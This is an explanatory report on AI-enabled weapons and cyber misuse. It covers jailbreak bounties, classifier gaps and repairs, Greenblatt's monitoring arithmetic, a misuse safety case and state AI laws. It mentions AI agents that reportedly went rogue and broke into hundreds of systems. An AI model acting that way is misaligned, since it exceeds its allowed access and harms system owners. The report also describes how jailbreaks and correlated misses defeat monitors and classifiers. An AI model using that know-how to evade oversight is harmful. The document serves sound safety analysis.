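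Both views are compatible with few people intending to carry out such an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 Americans have had enough training to carry out a biological attack throughout the past 25 years, and that one of them carried out the only deadly one. That is one attack per five million person-years. At that rate, if AI gave the same ability to 100 million more people who were no more violent than those already trained, they would carry out 20 attacks a year, while 100,000 more people would carry out one every 50 years.

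A single event is a very weak basis for a rate. By standard statistics, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fortieth of this one to almost six times as high. People who gain the ability through AI might also be more inclined to attack than scientists are, since years of training around colleagues may deter or expose some dangerous people. Still, the example shows that a low rate of intent is reassuring only if AI gives few people the necessary ability. The laboratory trial suggests that models from mid-2025 gave it to few or none, but that result doesn't establish the same for later models.

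There is better evidence that violent groups will use AI than that they will use it for biology. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said that it began using AI years ago. Juelich reports that the group has built AI into its combat and daily operations. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its staff viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the power grid, when asked. This evidence weakens the idea that people who intend to carry out attacks will ignore AI, but it also fits the prediction that they will mostly use it to get better at familiar kinds of violence.

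Many of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A resentful virologist already has most of the skill and might need help with only one or two stages. Such people are far rarer than chatbot users, but each has a much better chance of success. In the earlier example, the skilled tenth of the group accounted for nearly all of the risk. People with some training are therefore the group most worth studying, but the big trials left them out.

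Batalis points out that there have been fewer than about two dozen biological attacks in history, so nobody can be sure whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. It would be unwise to rely on either answer alone when deciding how well to protect a model.

### Chemical weapons and cyberattacks

The same chain applies to other kinds of misuse, but the stages differ in difficulty and a success does a different kind of damage.

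| Type of attack | What limits the harm | Work outside a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Immunity, medicine and how people behave | A great deal |
| Anthrax | The amount released and who is exposed | A great deal |
| Chemical weapon | The amount released and who is exposed | A great deal |
| Cyberattack | How many systems share the flaw, and how fast their owners respond | Often very little |

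A chemical weapon does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people generally has to make more of it or release it more effectively, and larger preparations are harder to hide. Anthrax is a biological weapon, but much the same applies to it because it does not normally pass from person to person.

Malware can copy itself like a contagious pathogen and spreads faster than any disease, but most of the damage is recoverable. Cyberattacks are a concern mainly because they have few physical stages, and an AI system can carry out much of the work instead of just giving advice. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of company and government systems. These were failures of control, not deliberate misuse, but they show that agents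 can get into real systems without a skilled human attacker.

A safeguard failure is therefore much closer to harm in cybersecurity than in biology, though the worst biological harm is larger and harder to undo. Cyberattacks are also common enough for defenders to study both successful and failed ones, so a developer can learn a good deal from real misuse about how well its safeguards work. For biological attacks, it has to rely mostly on trials and guesswork.

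### The Belfer Center's predictions

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, does this for an AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack. It examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

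Casper told Pazzanese that the group hopes to help prevent the first major attack or, failing that, to have a better-informed discussion ready so that governments can prevent a second. It counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Casper expects the danger to come from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the areas that companies and government institutes already test for. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a hosted one with poor safeguards.

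By that definition, a major attack could be far smaller than the catastrophes that worry Amodei. Aum's subway attack, which killed or severely injured 64 people, would just qualify. The five deaths from the anthrax letters would not be enough on their own. A cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without hurting anyone, and the NotPetya malware caused about ten times the required damage. The first major attack might therefore be little guide to the chance of an engineered epidemic.

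An attack that relied on a well-protected hosted model would prove Casper's expectation about safeguards wrong. But after an attack, almost any model that had helped would look poorly protected, so it would be easy to count the prediction as correct. A fair test requires someone to grade each model's safeguards before any attack.

If Casper is right, the first major attack will probably not involve the most carefully guarded model, because an attacker has no reason to use it when an easier model is capable enough. Strict safeguards would still matter for any help that only the guarded model could give.

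## How AI developers detect and repair failures in their safeguards

The developer of a hosted model can respond to jailbreaks much as a card company responds to fraud. The developer expects some jailbreaks to succeed, looks for the people responsible, closes their accounts and improves its filters. To prevent a biological attack this way, it has to notice the attacker before the model has given enough help to matter.

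### The working loop

Training a model to refuse is the first layer of protection, but it is weak by itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that many widely known universal jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models. Classifiers are the next layer. When one blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes it to a less capable model, so an honest user still gets some help.

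Developers also check whole accounts for patterns over time, because a user's requests may look harmless one at a time but suspicious together, and they ban people who break the rules. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It also bans accounts for reasons such as using the service from an unsupported country, so the total indicates little about weapons-related misuse.

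Each of these measures has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that filters can block legitimate scientists, monitoring accounts raises privacy problems, and identity checks may exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak so that it can find weaknesses before criminals do. Hackers in this bounty programme try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. The company also pays specialists to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

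Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on how many people know about it, how well it works, and how much a fix would inconvenience ordinary users. Usually the company can adjust a classifier. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because patching that one attack would not have been enough.

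In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations, partly to find jailbreaks that people were already using. By February 2026, it had given this work a lower priority because the results were not useful enough. The jailbreaks it reports learning about since May 2025 all came from bounty hunters and outside testers who, unlike attackers, had agreed to tell the company what they found.

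Safeguards can also fail because they aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. During that time, the company regularly sent test prompts to its own platform and two cloud services to check that the filters worked the same way on each. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull. A bounty for jailbreaks would not have exposed this failure, because no jailbreak was needed while the filters were off.

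### Failures that Anthropic accepts

Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company expects many minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests it blocks as a precaution, and some narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful task. It aims to find and fix the major ones, especially universal jailbreaks, before anyone can use them to do harm.

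According to the February report, making a biological weapon takes months, and Anthropic expects a non-expert to need "dozens of queries" spread over weeks or months. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact.

Anthropic accepted some exposure to highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, it predicted that they would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. How much this would help an attacker depends on whether the days are consecutive. Gaps between scattered days would keep interrupting a long project, but an unbroken five weeks might be long enough to get answers to most of the difficult questions.

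The record up to February 2026 was better than the forecast. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025. But the universal jailbreaks that testers found privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped, and it was still working to fix the latest one. It also acknowledged that a non-expert might be able to get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thought this unlikely, but was less confident in its safeguards if that judgment was wrong.

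Anthropic would rather block too much than too little, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health problems. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate people but thought a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted.

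### One repair, and what it cost

Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded on 12 June 2026, three days after the model became available, with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Every older and weaker model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Users regained access on 1 July.

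The repair took less than three weeks, which is fast by the standards of the old verified operating systems. The episode also showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users almost at once, although here the developer did so only after a government order.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has published a draft for criticism. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. A common scale should help developers decide what to repair first, but even an accurate score cannot show whether someone has already used the jailbreak.

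### Official tests of safeguard strength

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

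More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies attributes gains in resistance to engineering work on the safeguards, so a company that spends little on them can release a very capable model that is easy to misuse. Davies also finds that developers guard against misuse much better in biology than in most other subjects.

Several hours is a short time for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. AISI's testers are experts, so a novice would probably take longer and might be banned before succeeding. But a novice who gets a working jailbreak from someone else doesn't have to find one. The number of hours an expert needs may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

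The newest safeguards seem stronger than earlier ones. Before Fable 5 came out, company staff, private firms and government testers spent thousands of hours attacking it, and Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but as with the Air Force's tiger teams, a better team might have succeeded.

### Greenblatt's hundred queries

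In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, argues that a developer can stop weapon-makers even if each of its filters is fairly easy to fool. He proposes removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to people who have shown a passport. Several different monitoring models would check the biology model's conversations, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI.

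The argument depends on an imbalance between the two sides. An attacker who needs many answers has to fool the monitors every time, while the developer has to catch only one request. If an attack needs *n* queries and the developer has an independent chance *c* of catching each one, the attacker's chance of finishing uncaught is

(1 − *c*)^*n*

Greenblatt supposes that humans can read only one query in a thousand and that this gives the developer a 5 per cent chance of catching each dangerous query. The developer would still catch about 99.4 per cent of attackers before they finished an attack that took 100 dangerous queries, because the chance of missing all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

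The result is much less reassuring with many attackers, because the chance that at least one of 200 independent attackers finishes is about 70 per cent. Greenblatt raises this objection and replies that the developer should react to attempts. He says that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people using the model to build biological weapons, the developer should either close the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

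That reply works well in his example if attackers come one after another, because the chance that one completes an attack before the developer has caught four is only about 2.3 per cent. It works badly if they all try at once or if an attack needs fewer queries.

| Queries needed | Attackers who finish uncaught | Chance that at least one of 200 finishes | Chance that one finishes before the developer catches four |
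|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 70% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 30 | 21% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | over 99.9% | 97% |

If an attacker needed ten queries, the developer would need a 40 per cent chance of catching each one to stop 99.4 per cent of attackers. Greenblatt thought a weapon-maker would probably need at least hundreds of queries, and acknowledged that the argument might depend on this. Anthropic's more recent estimate of "dozens" is closer to the middle of the table. Models have improved since 2024 and can do more with each request, so the number of queries needed may be falling.

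Correlated misses are another weakness. Suppose that one attacker in 20 has a jailbreak that fools every monitor every time, and that the developer catches the other attackers' queries slightly more often, so that the average catch rate is still 5 per cent. About 5.4 per cent of attackers now finish 100 queries uncaught, nine times as many as before. Closing the service after four catches also helps less, because the developer never catches the attackers with the jailbreak. The chance that someone finishes before the service closes rises to about 20 per cent.

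Greenblatt tries to reduce this correlation by varying the monitors. Some would see only the question and others only the answer, and they would not all use the same model. He also wants teams of biologists and AI experts to test the whole system by attempting about 50 dangerous queries. He thinks the developer should go ahead only if the system would almost certainly catch such teams.

Human reviewers matter as much as the monitors. If the biology service handled a million queries a day, reviewers would have to read 1,000 of them, and on most days probably none would come from a weapon-maker. They would need to recognise the rare dangerous query before the attacker had finished. Greenblatt suggests suspending users during a review, which makes slow reviews less dangerous but doesn't help if the reviewer mistakes a weapons project for ordinary research.

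### Why cybercrime suits the loop better

Greenblatt sets a much looser standard for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He estimates that a developer could keep the damage below $100 million if it let through no more than 100,000 criminal queries, at an average of $1,000 in damage per query.

When harm builds up gradually, late detection still helps. A developer that bans a thief halfway through a series of robberies may prevent half the losses. It can also estimate the total damage and introduce stricter measures, such as identity checks, if the total gets too high. With a biological weapon, there may be no damage to measure until the attack, when the attacker has already received all the help the model will provide.

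The figure of $1,000 may now be too low. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its corporate customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When one instruction can set off hours of automated work, a developer can't judge the likely damage just by counting queries. The general contrast with biology still holds, since most of the harm in these cases came from repeated thefts that a ban could interrupt.

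### Five biology cases

In the same report, Anthropic describes in detail the five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biology and how the loop dealt with them. The company withholds the scientists' names, countries and methods.

| Research | What the biology classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya virus that could help it spread and evade immunity | Blocked the original requests |
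| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models, but weaker ones helped |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Allowed it |
| A collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them | Largely allowed it, by design |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it, by design |

In the chikungunya case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The request's subject and a link to a military research institute led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network behind them and told the authorities. The operator regained access within days, and the platform later began sending biology questions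 to other companies' more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's calculation, which treats a ban as the end of the attempt. At a catch rate of 5 per cent, someone who needs 100 answers and can return after every ban should expect about five bans, which would be only a nuisance. His proposal deals with this through passport checks and the threat of prosecution, which would deter an amateur in the United States more than a scientist at a state laboratory in a country that does not cooperate with the FBI.

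The bird flu case is more encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, far more than the hundred in Greenblatt's example, but had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the others blocked such work. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. So even slow detection may be tolerable if the classifiers reliably block the most useful answers in the meantime.

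In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Drafting a grant application is far from building a weapon, but the speed is a reason to doubt that useful help always takes weeks of conversation.

The two toxin projects got past Anthropic's classifiers because the company had designed them to stop novices from learning to make known weapons. The users were trained scientists working on new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts under its rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, which is much easier to apply than a rule about a scientist's intentions.

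Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both allow beneficial biological research and prevent harm, because the same request may serve either purpose. It wants to know who its users are, keep enough data to spot misuse, and offer the most advanced biological help only to people it has vetted. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so banning everyone linked to these institutions would mostly have stopped harmless work.

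David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, says in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks are manageable. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The cases support the claim that the company learns from its failures, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it catches people, because nobody knows how many similar projects it missed. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample even of the cases it found.

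### Where repair stops

None of this works for an open-weight model, which its developer can neither monitor nor recall, and Greenblatt says his proposals do not help in this case. He suggests that developers keep a model's weights private if the model would make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until society has strong defences against these weapons or other steps in making them are hard enough.

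A developer can still build some protection into the weights before release. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI considers progress on such protections more limited than for hosted models. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training by a user might undo it.

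Open-weight models are also catching up. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a separate test, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed US models.

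Some of that progress may come from the hosted models. In its September report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including the makers of GLM and DeepSeek, of secretly collecting millions of Claude's answers to train their models. This copying, called distillation, can transfer dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when few of the answers concern those subjects, but it does not transfer Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them, and it does not establish how much of any particular model's ability came from Claude.

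AISI's estimate covers cybersecurity, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. If the gap were the same, the abilities Fable 5 had in June 2026 would appear in open-weight models between October 2026 and January 2027. An attacker could then avoid Anthropic's monitoring by waiting a few months. The operator of the chikungunya platform did not have to wait, because other companies' models would already answer some of the questions Claude refused.

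## Estimating how much misuse risk remains

A developer that repairs its safeguards quickly still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to leave online. Knowing that experts need several hours to find a jailbreak is not enough, because the risk also depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

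In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to fill this gap. The group includes researchers from AISI and from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer of a hosted model, and they leave the risk threshold, *T*, unspecified.

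### What safeguards cost an attacker

The safety case is about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time.

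The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. The penalty is based on how long a different team takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

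The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with proven skill at breaking safeguards, pay them a bonus for succeeding, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. They would also let testers buy jailbreaks on the black market and take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest. Letting testers choose the order makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, because a real attacker needs the answers in a workable order.

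The next step converts the curves into delays. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model asks three useful questions a day and gets through 90 of them in a month. If getting past the safeguards for those 90 questions takes another two months, the novice needs three months to get equally far. The model assumes that the chance of success is then the same as it would have been after one month without safeguards. In general,

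chance with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice makes per day with the unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them.

How much a delay helps depends on when attackers give up, which experts have to estimate. In the made-up figures below, safeguards triple the time an attacker needs.

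| Time the attacker is willing to spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.07% | 0.58% | 0.17% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The safeguards stop everyone who quits after a month, because in that time they get only as far as they would in ten days without safeguards. The safeguards are much less effective against the most patient tenth, who account for 85 per cent of the remaining chance of success. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people would keep going for a year, and there is very little evidence about that.

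### From success rates to expected deaths

The expected harm in a year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how the attempts are spread over different lengths of time. The integral is the average in the last row of the table. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without its model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

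Suppose there are five attempts a year and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

| | Average chance of success | Chance of a successful attack each year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.0001 | about 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| Unprotected model | 0.001 | about 1 in 200 | 500 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.0002 | about 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Releasing the model would add 450 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 50 with them, so the safeguards remove 89 per cent of the added risk.

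The printed equation for the no-model case uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for attackers who have no model. Taken literally, the equation would put the expected toll without the model at 500 deaths, so releasing the protected model would seem to save 400 lives a year. Their written description makes clear that they meant to use the separate curve.

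The safeguards would still remove 89 per cent of the risk if there were 50 attempts a year instead of five, or if each success killed a million people, but the added deaths would rise above 50 a year. The developer has to compare the number of added deaths with its threshold. If one success in a hundred killed 100 million people while the rest killed 100,000, the average toll of a success would be about 1.1 million and the added deaths would rise to about 550 a year. A company that advertises only the share of risk its safeguards remove therefore leaves out the number of added deaths, which matters most for a catastrophe.

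An average of 50 deaths a year is also misleading about what the public would experience, because in almost every year nobody would die. Over 50 years, the release would raise the chance of at least one attack that kills 100,000 people from about 2.5 per cent to about 4.9 per cent.

### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind it and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

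The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed. If the release of a capable AI model encouraged more people to try, and the number rose from five to ten, the expected toll with safeguards would be 200 deaths instead of 100, and the added risk would triple from 50 deaths to 150. A developer can allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts after release, but it must use the lower number for the world without the AI model, because using the high number for both would hide part of the increase.

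Another assumption is that attackers keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. With very strong safeguards, the equation then gives attackers a lower chance of success than they would have had without any model, because they would be spending months on jailbreaks instead of reading textbooks. Some might do that, but a sensible attacker would give up on the model. A cautious developer should therefore never count a protected model as reducing the risk below what it would be without the model.

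How much a model helps, the most basic input, is also poorly known. Starting from 50 deaths a year, the effects compatible with Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial imply between 13 and 130 deaths with an unprotected model. The illustration's tenfold increase is well above that range, although the trial used models from 2025 and covered only part of the work. Even if the estimates of attempts, damage and the added chance of success were each off by at most a factor of three, the true number of added deaths could be anywhere from 2 to 1,350, rather than 50.

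*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a similar breakdown for cyberattacks, combining attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It includes a small survey of security experts and successful forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. People can at least compare these forecasts with a record of past worms, but nobody could check an added one-in-2,000 yearly chance of a biological attack by waiting to see what happens.

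Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and they are probably right when it is used to compare options. A developer can use it to see whether identity checks or better classifiers would reduce the risk more, since many of the errors affect both estimates equally. The model gives much weaker support for a claim that the risk is below a particular number. Making every input pessimistic would strengthen that claim, but they warn that overly pessimistic estimates may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

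### Why a month can be soon enough

The estimate can also go out of date, because releasing a model gives far more people the chance to find and share jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would set its own.

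They test it by simulating the worst case. Attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the safeguards useless. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as someone using an unprotected model. Over many runs, the average yearly risk climbs after the jailbreak appears and then levels off. In the example they plot, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare. The delay exists because novices still need weeks or months of work after the safeguards fail.

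The three-month figure depends on where the threshold is. In the illustration, a permanent jailbreak would eventually raise expected deaths from 100 a year to 500. A threshold of 400 would give the developer much longer to react than a threshold of 120. The month allowed for repairs also begins only when the developer notices the problem. If attackers kept a jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a repair that took another month would come too late, even though the developer had followed its policy.

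A more serious weakness is the assumption that novices gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. In the example safety case, experts put the useful limit at three, so a month of unrestricted access would provide about 90 answers. But an attacker who expected the developer to fix the jailbreak could ask all 90 questions in a day or two and save the answers. Repairing the safeguards would then stop only people who had not yet asked. Laboratory work may well raise questions that nobody could have asked in advance, which would make saved answers less useful, but the simulation does not test how much less.

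### Harms the method cannot handle

Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, a case where Greenblatt's arithmetic fails too. Their argument also fails when the harm occurs before the developer can respond, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

They also see a difficulty when there are many ways to cause a given harm, because no set of test requests can represent them all. They suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If the red team cannot get help even with those, it probably cannot get help with the rest.

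These limits make the method better suited to a slow biological project than to a fast, automated cyberattack. The method also covers only novices, whereas Anthropic's five biology cases all involved scientists. A developer would have to show separately that its model could not raise the risk from trained people above the threshold. In the example, the evidence for this is expert judgement based on tests of the model's abilities.

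### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate, a developer would still have to decide whether 50 added deaths a year are acceptable. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the safety case, notes that some developers may need stricter thresholds than others but does not propose a value.

Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's approach, according to Shah and colleagues, is to test a model for dangerous abilities and, if it has them, add protections aimed at "reducing risk down to adequate levels". Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available is numerical, but converting it into expected deaths would require all the other parts of the calculation.

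The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must estimate how likely and how severe each large-scale risk is, and may release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for attackers who get around the safeguards. But a developer can express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must set these criteria in advance, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers crucial because it prevents a developer from relaxing its standards when it wants to release a particular model.

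California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version set the first figure at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These figures specify how severe an incident must be, but not how probable it must be for the risk to count as material. A developer could argue either way about whether an added one-in-2,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths is material. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set their own thresholds.

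New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter. It would have banned the release of any model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this approach because it would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amended law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk.

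| Rule | Harm it covers | Limit on releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Large-scale risks that the developer identifies | The developer must find the risk acceptable under criteria it set beforehand |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The developer must follow its own published framework |
| Original New York bill | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | No release that creates an "unreasonable risk" |
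| Amended New York law | Same as California | Same as California |

None of the four sets a maximum probability, although regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors use numerical targets. The original New York bill came closest to setting an outside limit on risk, but it would have left the courts to decide which risks were unreasonable.

The state laws also give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep the added risk below ten deaths a year than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The framework rules apply only to companies with revenue above $500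 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

New York's financial regulator might still require companies to publish numerical estimates of risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives the regulator broad power to make rules, which California's law does not give its own agency. Whether the regulator could set a maximum level of risk is less clear, since the legislature removed the law's ban on unreasonable risk. The firm adds that both state laws could face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

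The state laws are more precise than the safety case about risks from publicly available information. They exclude these risks only if similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous answers by saying that a rival's chatbot gives them too. Clymer and colleagues compare the world with and without one developer's assistant. If two companies offered equally dangerous models, each could show that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the two models together had greatly increased the risk.

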